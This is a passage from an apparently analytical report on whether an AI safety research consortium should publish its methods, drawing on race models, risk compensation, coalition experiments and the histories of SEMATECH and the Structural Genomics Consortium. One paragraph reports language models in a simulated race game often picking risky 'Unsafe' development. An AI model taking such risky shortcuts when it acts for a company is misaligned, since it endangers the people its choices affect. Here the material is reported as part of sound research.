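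Using safety research as the reward for joining has a more basic difficulty, which is that every developer that stays outside without the research adds to the danger members face. A consortium could avoid this by publishing its safety methods and reserving something else for members, such as a say in drafting standards.

### Risk compensation

Outsiders may respond to a new safety method by taking more risk, which is called risk compensation, and so may not become safer. For example, a developer could train more powerful models sooner or test them less.

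Suppose the outsiders in the five-developer example adopt the published method but then speed up until each adds 3 points of risk instead of 1. Two members would bear 21 each, so they would not pay for the method. Three would bear 15.67 each and would go ahead. A fourth developer bears 9 outside and would bear 12 inside, so it stays out. Total risk is 9, higher than the 5 without risk compensation but still below the 11 under secrecy. The outsiders' extra risk also raises membership from two to three, because the safety two members would gain is no longer worth what they would pay.

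The outcome is worse if members speed up too. If all five developers end at 3 points each, the method lowers total risk by only 5 points, and its cost is worth paying only if at least four of them share it.

How likely this is depends partly on what the method does. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, published as a journal article in 2016, modelled teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus precaution wins, and it causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. If no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, each chooses

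*s* = μ / (*en*),

or full precaution if this comes to more than 1. Here *n* is the number of teams and *e* is their enmity, which is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2 and the chance is 80%.

The paper does not model safety research, but its equations can show the effect of a published method. Suppose a method halves the speed that teams lose for each unit of precaution, as a faster safety test might. This would change their choices as much as doubling μ. With two teams, both would then take full precautions, and with five teams the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 60%.

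Suppose instead that precautions slow a team as much as before, but the method makes disaster a fifth less likely at every level of precaution. If two teams kept their precautions at 0.5, the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to 40%. But reducing precautions to win now adds less risk, so both teams reduce theirs to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises to 60%. The race becomes safer than it was before the method only if the method removes more than half the danger at each level. By then both teams have dropped all their precautions and can't gain any more speed that way.

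Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes the same pattern in a model by Robert Trager and four colleagues. This model is the closest of these to open publication because it covers a safety breakthrough that researchers have shared with every relevant company. Companies can accept more risk in return for better performance, and competition can push them to do this until the breakthrough no longer makes them safer. But a company already at the limit of what is technically possible can't perform much better, so better safety methods do make it safer.

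This implies that published safety research may do the most good when it reaches the developers that care least about safety, provided they use it. They have little caution left to give up, whereas a moderately careful developer has more room to respond by speeding up.

The group considers it highly unlikely that a safety improvement would increase total risk in practice. For that to happen, the improvement must work at every level of performance, as in the second calculation above, and a particular rule must determine who wins. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied states instead of companies and found that risk compensation could weaken or reverse the benefit of making the riskiest technologies safer if competitors are not yet deploying them. Greater safety may persuade those competitors to start.

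*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize, where a catastrophe at any of them destroys the business of all three. Each puts 5% of its computing power into safety research, which builds knowledge that reduces later danger. The starting scenario has a 75% chance of catastrophe.

If safety research becomes 25% more productive and the laboratories don't change their speed, the chance falls to 63%. But the laboratories respond by raising the share of computing power they spend on making models more capable from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tested, faster development cancelled 26% to 34% of the gain. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, not a forecast, but they show how risk compensation can reduce a benefit without eliminating it.

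There is little direct evidence of this behaviour among AI developers. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that training on human feedback, by making models more reliable, may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. It would be hard to establish what those companies would have released otherwise.

### How AI race models treat safety knowledge

Most models of AI races can't directly show whether a consortium should publish, because no developer in them can use another's safety research. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its own level of safety, and more safety slows it down. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, each state learns on its own how to use a technology safely, at a pace that depends partly on chance. In Gan's model, each laboratory's safety effort is fixed.

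Armstrong and colleagues' model helps to explain when a developer would want its rivals to be safer. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals, and 0 if there is a disaster. When enmity is 0.5, turning a rival's disaster into a success is worth 0.5 to the team. When enmity is 1, it is worth nothing, because the team regards losing as no better than a disaster. The five-developer example assumes that everyone wants to avoid catastrophe whoever causes it. Members that would rather see a domestic competitor succeed than cause a disaster might not feel the same about a developer in a rival country.

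*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) treats safety knowledge as common to everyone. Two firms each choose how fast to develop AI, while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate that neither controls. When the more advanced firm's capabilities exceed the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Nobody in the model pays for safety research, so neither firm can free-ride on the other's spending.

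In this model, faster safety progress encourages restraint, because firms that keep pace with safety don't have to slow down as much and so give up less profit. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and let *b* be the rate at which profits grow when both firms race. If the risk of disaster is constant above the threshold, the firms do at least as well by keeping pace with safety as by racing when that risk is at least (1 − *g*)*b*. Raising *g* from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers this minimum risk by a third.

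Publication could plausibly raise *g* if it lets more researchers build on one another's results. Its effect on speed would then be the opposite of that in Gan's model, where better safety research leads laboratories to race faster. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and avoid all risk by staying at the threshold, whereas Gan's laboratories each commit to a constant speed and face some danger at any speed. Even in Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing can remain an equilibrium when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

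Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, questions whether shared harm encourages restraint at all. In Tan's model, two players compete to deploy a system that could ruin both of them. A player that waits while its rival deploys suffers as much from a failure as if it had deployed the system itself, so the size of the harm has no effect on when the players deploy. This argument applies when the rival will go ahead anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leading firm reduces the danger by pausing, so a greater risk of disaster can lead it to slow down.

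Tan's argument weakens the case for publishing less than it weakens the case for waiting. A developer that can't protect itself by waiting may still be able to do so by making its rival's system less likely to fail.

These models cover the publication of safety research, not of research that makes AI more capable. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, considered openness about safety measures plausibly beneficial, both for people alive now and for future generations. Openness about source code and science worried him more, because it could bring competitors so close together that the winner could not use any safety method that caused delay or limited performance and still win.

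Gan concludes instead that if every laboratory immediately published all its capability research, none could get ahead and the reason to race would disappear. In Gan's scenario, the period of most rapid progress would then last 69 months instead of 18. But Gan notes that real releases come late, leave some research private and also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Bostrom's concern seems more relevant to this partial openness. A safety consortium may face it too, since some methods for controlling a model also make it more useful.

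Sharing can also be part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a technology race in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees in return not to pursue a dangerous technology. The paper compares this to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that gave up nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power. Each side can enforce the bargain, since the leader can stop sharing and the laggard can start racing again. The discoveries in the model are general technical advances, and the paper does not model investment in safety. But a similar bargain over safety research would require the leader to hold some of it back, because a consortium cannot offer a method it has already published in exchange for an outsider's restraint.

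## Laboratory experiments on joining a group whose benefits are shared

The models so far assume that firms and countries work out what is best for them and expect everyone else to do the same. Experimenters can check this by putting people in a similar position, with real money at stake, and seeing who joins.

### Keeping the gains or sharing them

The experiment closest to the question of open publication is about clean technology. Bosetti, Heugues and Tavoni, in *Luring others into climate action* (2017), recruited 434 students at Bocconi University in Milan and had them play in groups of seven. Each student received 50 units of play money, worth 5 cents each, to split between two projects. A unit in project A returned 10 to the student but cost all seven players 1 each. A unit in project B returned 6 to the student and cost nobody anything. Project A was better for the individual, but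 the group gained only 3 from each unit in A, compared with 6 from each unit in B. If the group put more than 105 of its 350 units into A, there was a 50% chance that everyone would lose all their earnings. The instructions did not mention climate change.

In most versions of the game, students first decided whether to join a coalition, which needed at least two members. Joining committed each member to putting only 5 units into A in a coalition of two, 9 in a coalition of four, and 15 if all seven joined. The outsiders then learned how large the coalition was and invested as they liked. Unless everyone joined, the group could stay within the limit only if the outsiders also put little into A.

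The coalition could also make B more profitable, much as joint research might make a clean technology cheaper. Each member raised B's return by 2% in some versions and 7% in others. The higher return went either to members alone (a leakage rate of 0) or to all seven players (a leakage rate of 1).

Whether members share the higher return with outsiders changes the reward for joining. With four members and a 7% gain, each member earns 300 units if the group just stays within the limit. A member who leaves earns 279 if the remaining three keep the higher return to themselves, and 316 if they share it. Game theory predicts that all seven students will join when members keep the 7% gain, and that only two will join in each of the other versions.

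The students played eight paid rounds and changed groups before each one. These are the averages:

| Gain per member | Who receives it | Coalition size | Groups with a coalition | Groups within the limit | Units in A per outsider | Units in A, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coalition allowed | – | – | – | 11% | 27.3 | 191 |
| None | – | 1.7 | 57% | 17% | 29.2 | 166 |
| 2% | Members | 2.5 | 84% | 19% | 30.1 | 154 |
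| 2% | Everyone | 1.8 | 64% | 32% | 24.0 | 137 |
| 7% | Members | 4.3 | 99% | 44% | 26.6 | 117 |
| 7% | Everyone | 2.5 | 79% | 41% | 26.4 | 139 |

Coalitions were larger when members kept the gain. In the versions with the 7% gain, the average coalition had 4.3 students when members kept the gain and 2.5 when they shared it, a drop of 42%. With the 2% gain, the drop was 28%. The Centre for Climate Change Economics and Policy, in its summary of *Luring others into climate action*, reports that 40% fewer countries join an agreement that shares its innovations. That figure comes from the versions with the 7% gain.

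These averages include groups in which no coalition formed, which made up 21% of groups when members shared the larger gain and 1% when they kept it. Where a coalition formed, it had about three members with sharing and 4.3 without, a drop of about 30%. In an earlier draft, Bosetti, Heugues and Tavoni (2014) wrote that when members shared the gain, groups were less likely to reach a "pivotal size", meaning one large enough to draw outsiders into cooperating. They did not specify that size, so the nearest measure is the share of groups that formed any coalition.

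Sharing also drew outsiders towards B, but much more clearly with the 2% gain. The average outsider put 24 units into A when everyone received that gain, compared with 30 when only members did. With the 7% gain there was almost no difference. Part of the reason is that sharing made the coalitions smaller, which left each outsider less room to invest in A safely. The researchers' regression implies that, for coalitions of equal size, outsiders put about 2.7 fewer units into A when they received the 7% gain.

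Oddly, the smaller reward had the larger effect. A coalition of two raises B's return from 6 to only 6.24 with the 2% gain, and to 6.84 with the 7% gain. The outsiders may have acted more to return a favour than to earn more money. Chance may also have contributed, since each version used only 63 to 84 students, who kept meeting in different combinations.

Whether sharing helped overall depended on the size of the gain. With the 2% gain, it raised the proportion of groups that stayed within the limit from 19% to 32%. With the 7% gain, the proportions were 44% without sharing and 41% with it, a difference well within chance, but sharing raised the group's investment in A from 117 units to 139. (One of the paper's summary statements has this total falling in both cases, which its own figures contradict.)

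A rough calculation from the averages gives expected earnings of about 165 units per person when members shared the small gain and 140 when they kept it. With the large gain, expected earnings were about 190 units when members shared it and 210 when they kept it. Bosetti and colleagues similarly recommend sharing the technology with outsiders when the gains are modest, and committing in advance to keep some of the knowledge inside the coalition when the gains are large.

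AI safety research is probably closer to the case of modest gains, because few safety methods are likely to save a developer as much as the 7% gain could save a student. If all seven students joined, that gain raised B's return to 8.94, almost the 9 that A paid after its cost to the investor, so acting safely would have cost a student almost nothing.

The game leaves out several things that matter to a consortium. Members gained automatically by joining, so nobody had to pay for research and no member could cut its research because of leakage. Outsiders did not compete with members for customers. A better return on B could only make A less attractive, which ruled out risk compensation. No version gave members a head start before sharing, though the industrial models suggest that a head start might be enough to hold a consortium together.

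### Why people join or refuse

In other experiments, everyone benefits from what a coalition does, as they would from a consortium that publishes everything. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl found in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009) that people do form groups that bind their members to contribute, and that cooperation rises when they do, but success is not guaranteed.

In *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation* (2025), Detemple and Kosfeld largely reproduced those results in groups of four and then tested larger groups. Each of their 308 students had 10 points to keep or contribute. In a group of four, each contributed point gave every player 0.6 points, including those who contributed nothing. Students first said whether they were willing to commit to contributing. The volunteers then voted, and if all of them agreed, each had to contribute everything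 and pay a fee of 1 point.

Two members are enough to make such an agreement profitable, since each then earns 11 instead of 10. Theory therefore predicts that two people will join and the other two will free-ride. The agreements students made covered 83% of the group on average, or about 3.3 of the four people, but students reached an agreement in only 39% of rounds.

Both results seem to come from a dislike of free-riders. If three players commit and the fourth does not, each member earns 17 and the outsider earns 28. Members would earn only 10 without an agreement, yet about a fifth of students always voted against agreements that covered most of the group but left somebody out. The same students almost always voted in favour when everyone had volunteered.

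Such people are a bigger obstacle in larger groups, which are more likely to include at least one, and one is enough to block an agreement. Detemple and Kosfeld found at least one in 42% of groups of four, 77% of groups of eight and 90% of groups of twelve. Groups of four reached an agreement in 39% of rounds, groups of eight in 15% and groups of twelve in 11%. Holding out sometimes worked in small groups. After a vote blocked an agreement covering most of the group, a student who had stayed out volunteered in the next round 45% of the time, compared with 28% in the larger groups.

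Publication might therefore reduce a consortium's membership for a reason that the economic models leave out. A developer could refuse to join, even when joining is profitable, because it resents paying for research that its rivals get free. A consortium can limit this loss of members by starting with whoever is willing instead of requiring every volunteer to agree.

The terms of membership also matter. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2010), tested several sets of terms with 500 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. The payoffs had the same form as in the earlier illustration of safety effort, where a coalition never grows beyond three members. When members had to contribute the amount best for the coalition, an average of 3.5 students per group joined, close to the predicted maximum of three.

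The researchers then halved the required contribution. In theory this could support a coalition of six, because members have less to gain by leaving, but only 3.2 students joined on average. In a third version, once members knew how many had joined, each proposed a minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal became binding on all of them. Coalitions grew to an average of 5.1 members, and average contributions across the whole group rose from 12.1 to 14.8.

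Dannenberg and colleagues suggest that joining felt less risky under this rule because members could see how many people had stayed out before deciding how much to give. But under it, larger coalitions fell further short of the contribution that would have been best for their members. Contributions were highest, at 22.1, when all ten students had to take part in setting the minimum, but this was still less than half of the best possible level of 50.

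This is evidence that a consortium that publishes its research can attract members by giving them a say over its rules, even when outsiders get the same benefits. The students could set only their own obligations. A company that helps write an industry standard may also influence what its rivals have to do, which is probably a stronger attraction. The experiment is weaker evidence that a consortium can grow just by asking less of its members.

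### Races with a rival ahead

These experiments leave out the risk of falling behind a competitor, which AI developers face. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired about 340 people online and had each play a company developing a new technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units.

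Unsafe choices also built up a risk that the winner would lose everything. This risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version, for a player who always chose Unsafe, and half that for a player who chose it half the time.

The researchers had preregistered the hypotheses that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither hypothesis. In an exploratory analysis, people responded more to their opponents. If a participant had just chosen Safe in a level race, their odds of switching to Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high when the opponent had played Unsafe as when the opponent had played Safe.

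The finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a participant was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This estimate is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out what participants did in the first round. When the participant had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent had chosen Safe, being behind lowered the estimated odds of another Unsafe choice.

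The rules also gave players who were behind a reason to play Unsafe. Only a player who won or tied could suffer the setback, so a player certain to lose could choose Unsafe every time and collect the higher payments without risk. A developer far behind the leaders may be in a similar position if its models are too weak to cause a disaster, but its risk grows as it catches up.

The experiment did not include safety research that players could share. If its result carries over to such research, an outsider that is behind will be most willing to adopt published methods that don't slow it down, and least willing to adopt a careful but slow testing procedure.

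The comparison between risk levels has some bearing on risk compensation. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%. They tended to choose it more often at 10%, in a version the researchers added later, but that difference was not statistically significant after the first round. In this game, unlike in an AI accident, the danger fell only on the player who took the risk.

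In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same race. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rates for seven models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. People's strategies varied widely, while most of the models kept to a narrow range.

Being behind had no consistent effect on the models. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. But when the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the model chose Unsafe less often when it was last (50%) than when it was leading (63%).

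The models may not always have understood the race. In a separate test, Pham and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. That model was not one of the seven, so they may not have had the same problem. The results are of little use for predicting what a company's managers would do. If an outsider left such decisions to AI agents, its response to being behind could depend on the model and the wording of the instructions.

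### How far students resemble firms and states

The students at Bocconi earned €13.20 on average, including €5 for turning up. They did not know who else was in their group, and the other members could not reward or punish them afterwards. Experiments like this are better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size.

Anonymity probably made the students' coalitions smaller than real ones would be. AI companies know who has joined and who hasn't, they can negotiate before deciding, and membership may improve their standing with customers and governments. These reasons to belong would remain even if a real consortium published its results, so it might lose a smaller proportion of its members than the students' coalitions did.

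However, companies may also follow financial incentives more closely than students do. In the version with the 7% gain, sharing should in theory have reduced the coalition from seven members to two, but it actually reduced it from 4.3 to 2.5. If companies behave more as the theory predicts, the 40% figure understates the loss. The experiment doesn't show which of these influences is stronger.

The small stakes in these experiments matter most for the results about fairness. A student loses little money by turning down a profitable agreement because someone else is free-riding. A company's board would have to justify the same choice to its shareholders, so resentment is probably a weaker force among firms. It may be stronger among states, whose governments answer to voters. When the United States decided to leave the Kyoto Protocol and later the Paris Agreement, the remaining countries faced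 arguments about whether they should keep contributing while it did not.

Unlike AI developers, the players in the coalition experiments also had the same money and the same choices as one another. Bosetti's students knew exactly how much their group could put into A before risking disaster, whereas AI developers don't know where their limit is. Bosetti and colleagues cite another experiment in which cooperation dropped sharply when players were unsure of the limit.

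## The record of earlier consortia and of safety technology given to rivals

Companies and governments have made similar choices with far more at stake than the students had. Chip makers and drug companies have paid for joint research that outsiders could use in part or in full, and the United States has told rivals how to make their nuclear weapons safer. Nobody assigned these firms and countries to groups at random, so it is hard to separate the effect of leakage from other changes at the time.

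### SEMATECH and its equipment suppliers

In 1987, as US chip makers lost ground to Japanese competitors, 14 of them formed SEMATECH, a consortium for research on manufacturing methods. The Defense Department paid about half of its annual budget of roughly $200 million. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that each member contributed 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and could leave after giving two years' notice. Members also lent about 220 of the 400 technical staff at SEMATECH's site in Austin, Texas, for stays of six to 30 months.

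SEMATECH at first had rules to limit what non-members gained from its work. An equipment maker that developed a machine with its help could not sell that machine to non-members for a year. Members had exclusive use of SEMATECH's own knowledge for two years, after which other US firms could license it for a nominal fee. Non-members objected to the equipment rule, and so did the equipment makers, which wanted to sell to everybody. SEMATECH suspended that rule in late 1991 and also dropped the two-year exclusive licence. Members kept the right to take new machines first, which gave them a lead of six to nine months.

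If a generation of equipment stays current for three years, that lead reserves between 17% and 25% of its value for members. In Atallah's model, reserving only 7% would hold together an industry of 14 firms. The figure would be 42% if firms took no sales from one another, but chip makers compete hard, so 7% is probably the better guide.

Most of what leaked to firms outside SEMATECH went through its equipment suppliers. SEMATECH spent less than $30 million on projects with equipment makers in 1989, and about $130 million of its $233 million budget in 1991. Any firm that bought an improved machine got the improvement without having to read a paper or repeat an experiment, and the suppliers were free to sell abroad.

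Grindley, Mowery and Silverman (1994) report in *SEMATECH and collaborative research* that SEMATECH originally aimed to develop the next generation of manufacturing technology, but found this hard to achieve. It turned instead to generic technology and to strengthening the equipment industry, and these more modest goals produced significant results. A speaker at a National Academies symposium also credited it with leading the industry to test tools jointly and draw up common technology roadmaps. Rivals may find it easier to agree on this kind of work than to share what makes their own factories better, but outsiders can also use this kind of work most easily.

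### Why three members left

LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced their withdrawal in January 1992, and Harris followed a year later. AT&T reportedly gave notice in early 1994 that it might leave too. The first two announcements came within months of the end of the exclusivity rule, as one would expect if firms had realised they could get the same machines without paying.

The companies gave a different reason. All the former members complained that SEMATECH had shifted from developing processes for more advanced chips to giving cash to equipment companies. In terms of the first section's inequality, their complaint was that the research had become less valuable to them (a lower *V*), not that too much of it leaked (a higher *L*).

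The two explanations overlap, because the equipment grants were also the part of the programme that helped outsiders most. A company that resented paying for its competitors' machines might well have described its objection as a disagreement about the direction of the research. But SEMATECH had already dropped the one-year rule when the members left, and there is no record of what they would have done if it had kept the rule. Leakage may have contributed to the departures, but the evidence that it caused them is weak.

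Many of the firms that never joined don't look like free-riders either. Under the minimum fee, a firm with $20 million in sales would have paid 5% of its sales, while the maximum fee meant a firm with $3 billion paid only 0.5%. Executives at Cypress Semiconductor and other smaller companies said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more. Foreign-owned firms could not join at all. Irwin and Klenow report that SEMATECH turned down Hitachi's US subsidiary in 1988, and *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) reports that it turned away NEC, which had a US plant, the same year.

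SEMATECH's later history is better evidence about free-riding than the departures are. Irwin and Klenow reasoned that if SEMATECH existed to fund research whose results leak to other firms, it needed both the government subsidy and the equipment rule, since firms would otherwise let others pay. The equipment rule was gone by 1992, and the subsidy ended in fiscal 1996. The members kept paying, and according to Flamm and Wang they contributed more than before the subsidy ended. SEMATECH then admitted foreign companies, and by the early 2000s its successor had 13 members, eight of them American.

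SEMATECH kept most of its members for more than a decade, even though its results reached outsiders through ordinary equipment sales. Membership still offered benefits that buying the machines did not. Members got new equipment first and influenced which projects went ahead. When the US General Accounting Office surveyed their executives in 1991, several said that SEMATECH's technology spread most easily through "people-to-people interaction", and that sending staff to Austin had been useful. Intel estimated that it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production, for about $17 million a year in contributions. A company saving that much has little reason to leave just because its competitors save something too.

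### What SEMATECH did to research spending

In Atallah's model, members do less research as leakage rises. Irwin and Klenow looked at whether SEMATECH's members had cut their research. They compared research spending as a share of sales from 1970 to 1993 at 71 listed US firms, six of which were SEMATECH members at some point. They controlled for permanent differences between firms, firm age, industry-wide changes from year to year and each firm's spending the year before.

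Membership lowered a firm's research spending by between 1 and 1.8 percentage points of sales. A reduction of 1.4 points would have cut the members' combined spending by about $300 million a year, or 9% of the industry's research spending. Irwin and Klenow concluded that firms had joined mainly to stop duplicating one another's work. Spending should have risen if the purpose had been to fund research that individual firms neglect because rivals can use the results. They could conclude much less about profits, investment and productivity because those estimates were imprecise.

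Flamm and Wang obtained some of the same data and could not reproduce many of the results. The published table had swapped the figures for spending relative to sales and relative to assets. One published estimate, a fall of about one percentage point, was close to zero in their analysis. Twelve of the 71 firms were not directly involved in making or designing chips. Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and five more years, but the estimates remained unstable. They concluded, with reservations, that SEMATECH had probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat.

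They also disputed what such a fall would mean. As d'Aspremont and Jacquemin had shown, firms that plan their research together spend less than they would separately when little of it leaks between them, so lower spending does not prove that they were only avoiding duplication. Sharing can also raise spending. Suppose two companies each need the same three preliminary studies before starting their own projects. If they split the cost, both projects may become worth doing when neither was before. A shared set of safety tests could similarly make further safety work affordable for a developer that would not have built the tests alone.

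Two findings hint at how much outsiders received. A doctoral study by John Horrigan, which Flamm and Wang summarise, tracked share prices when SEMATECH announced technical results. Members that both made chips and used them in their own products, such as IBM, benefited strongly, while members that only made chips benefited little. Some non-members also seemed to gain slightly. The second finding is that in 1998 research spending jumped across the chip industry but rose much less at SEMATECH's members. Flamm and Wang speculate that members could hold back because they were already ahead, while other firms had to spend heavily to catch up. If so, outsiders had not received everything that mattered, even years after the exclusivity rule ended.

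### Evidence from many consortia

SEMATECH is a single case, and its subsidy was unusually large. Japan's government organised many research consortia, and Branstetter and Sakakibara, in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), studied about 145 of those formed between 1980 and 1992. They counted the patents that each consortium's members applied for in areas matching its goals, before, during and after the project. Where possible, they compared members with similar firms outside the consortium. They also controlled for research spending, to test whether a consortium did more than supply money.

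Consortia did better when their members had more to learn from one another, and somewhat worse when the members sold competing products, though the second result was less robust. They did best when they concentrated on basic research, but that finding rests on a smaller sample, the 53 consortia with survey answers on how basic the work was. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Japanese Research Consortia* (1997), found that firms that joined consortia often spent more on research and got more out of it, partly because knowledge passed between members. SEMATECH's members, by contrast, seem to have spent less on research.

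These findings are mixed for a safety consortium. Its members compete directly, which was associated with weaker results in Japan. But much safety research is basic, and developers that build similar systems can learn a lot from one another, both of which favor a consortium. The Japanese government also tried to bring together firms that had complementary skills and were not direct rivals, which an alliance of leading AI developers can't do.

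Branstetter and Sakakibara measured what consortium members gained but not what knowledge reached outsiders. If the comparison firms learned from a consortium's work, their patenting would have risen too, making membership look less useful than it was.

*R&D Spillovers through RJV Cooperation* (Banal-Estañol, Duso and colleagues, 2022) looked at both groups, using data on about 830 listed US companies. Of these, 185 took part in a total of 458 research joint ventures between 1985 and 1999. The ventures were mostly large collaborations that had registered with the government in return for some protection from antitrust law. For each company, the researchers calculated two totals of all other firms' research spending. One gave more weight to firms that patented similar technology, and the other gave more weight to firms that sold similar products.

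The table converts their estimates into the effect of a 10% rise in each total on a company's market value relative to its assets.

| Whose research spending rises by 10% | Effect on venture members | Effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with similar technology | +3.1% | +2.5% |
| Firms selling similar products | −0.5% | −0.8% |

Outsiders therefore gained about four-fifths as much as members from research in their field. The totals cover all the research that firms did, most of it outside any joint venture, so the estimates measure how well companies used the knowledge around them. They don't show how much of a consortium's output leaked to outsiders. The gap in the first row is small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate. The gap in the second row is statistically clearer and suggests that membership gives some protection when competitors improve.

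The study also modelled which companies joined. Companies surrounded by more research in their own field were more likely to join, which conflicts with a simple account of free-riding, where they might be expected to stay out and learn for free. Larger companies, companies with more patents and companies that spent more on research relative to their capital were also more likely to join.

When a competitor in the same joint venture raised its research spending, members tended to reduce theirs. Banal-Estañol and colleagues could not tell whether the members were avoiding duplicated work or had quietly stopped competing on research. The difference matters for AI safety because ten developers lose nothing by sharing one good test, but if each relies on the others to look for dangers, they may miss some that they would have found separately.

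### The cost of using other people's research

Why would the firms best able to learn from outside be the keenest to join? Part of the answer comes from Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who argued in *Innovation and Learning* (1989) that a firm's research has two products. It yields new results, and it also maintains the firm's ability to understand and use results from elsewhere. They later made the term "absorptive capacity" famous for this ability. In a simplified form of their model,

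*usable knowledge = own research + a × (what leaks from other firms + public science),*

where *a* is the fraction of outside knowledge that the firm can absorb, between 0 and 1. The firm's own research raises *a*.

Suppose 10 units of outside research are freely available. A firm that does no research and has an *a* of 0 gets nothing from them. A firm that does 2 units of its own and can absorb 40% of the outside research gains 4 more, for a total of 6. If a third unit of its own research raises *a* to 50%, the total becomes 8, so the third unit adds 2. The more outside research there is, the more valuable the firm's own research becomes. Publication can therefore lead an outsider to do more research, whereas we would expect it to do less if reading took no effort. This effect is strongest when the outside knowledge is difficult to learn.

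Absorptive capacity also changes the decision to join. In the first section's example, weak capacity was a reason to join, because other members' engineers helped the developer to use the research. If membership brings no such help, the fraction *a* applies inside the consortium as well as outside, and the developer joins when

*a(1 − L)V + M > c + d.*

With those figures and half the research published, a developer that can use all the research would gain 6 at a cost of 5, so it joins. A developer that can use only half of it would gain 3.5 at the same cost, so it stays out. This fits what Banal-Estañol and colleagues found, since more capable firms have more to gain from the unpublished research that outsiders don't receive.

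Weak developers may therefore stay outside a consortium and make poor use of what it publishes. More open publication would do little to help them use it. Bringing visiting staff into the laboratory, as SEMATECH did, could help more, and so could tools that require little expertise. A developer can run a finished test more easily than rebuild one from a description, much as a chip maker could buy a better machine without knowing how SEMATECH had improved it.

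### A consortium that publishes everything

The Structural Genomics Consortium comes closest to a leakage rate of 1. The non-profit began work in 2004 with money from the Wellcome Trust, Canadian public funders and the drug company GlaxoSmithKline. Its scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of human proteins that matter for medicine and put them in a public database. They later added chemical probes, which are small molecules that block a particular protein so that researchers can see what it does. The consortium does not patent its results, and companies that never paid can use them on the same terms as those that did.

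When everything leaks, (1 − *L*)*V* is zero and the condition for joining becomes *M* > *c* + *d*, so firms should pay only if the other benefits of membership outweigh the fee and the harm from what they disclose. The most important of these benefits is a say in which proteins the scientists study. Thousands of proteins might be useful for drug discovery, and a member can put one it cares about on the list, while outsiders can use only what happens to be published.

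Nominating a protein could reveal a company's drug plans to its competitors. *Open Data Partnerships between Firms and Universities* (Markus Perkmann and Henri Schildt, 2015) examines how the consortium dealt with this. The consortium stood between the companies and the public, and combined the companies' requests so that rivals could not see who had asked for what. This arrangement reduces *d* in the inequality. It also let academic scientists pursue their own goals, which made them more willing to work on problems that companies had chosen.

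The other benefits come from contact with the research while it is under way. Company scientists follow projects before the results are final, and some develop chemical probes jointly with the consortium's researchers. By the time a structure is public, they may already know how to produce the protein and which experiments failed, little of which appears in a database entry.

The funders named in the consortium's papers give a rough record of membership. Papers from the late 2000s name three large drug companies: GlaxoSmithKline, Merck and Novartis. Those from around 2013 name eight. In the late 2010s the number was still eight or nine, although GlaxoSmithKline and Lilly had left and Bayer had joined. Publishing everything therefore did not lead to the collapse that the models predict at full leakage.

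Charities and governments paid much of the cost, however, so the drug companies never had to support the consortium alone. Knowing a protein's shape is also only an early step towards a drug, so a company can give that knowledge away and still patent and sell the medicine it develops.

An AI safety consortium could copy this method of choosing topics. Members could confidentially propose the weaknesses they most want to understand, and a neutral body could combine the proposals, commission the research and publish the results. A developer would then have a reason to pay even if its competitors could read all the results. Some of those results, unlike protein structures, would be dangerous to publish before developers had fixed the weaknesses.

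### Locks for nuclear weapons

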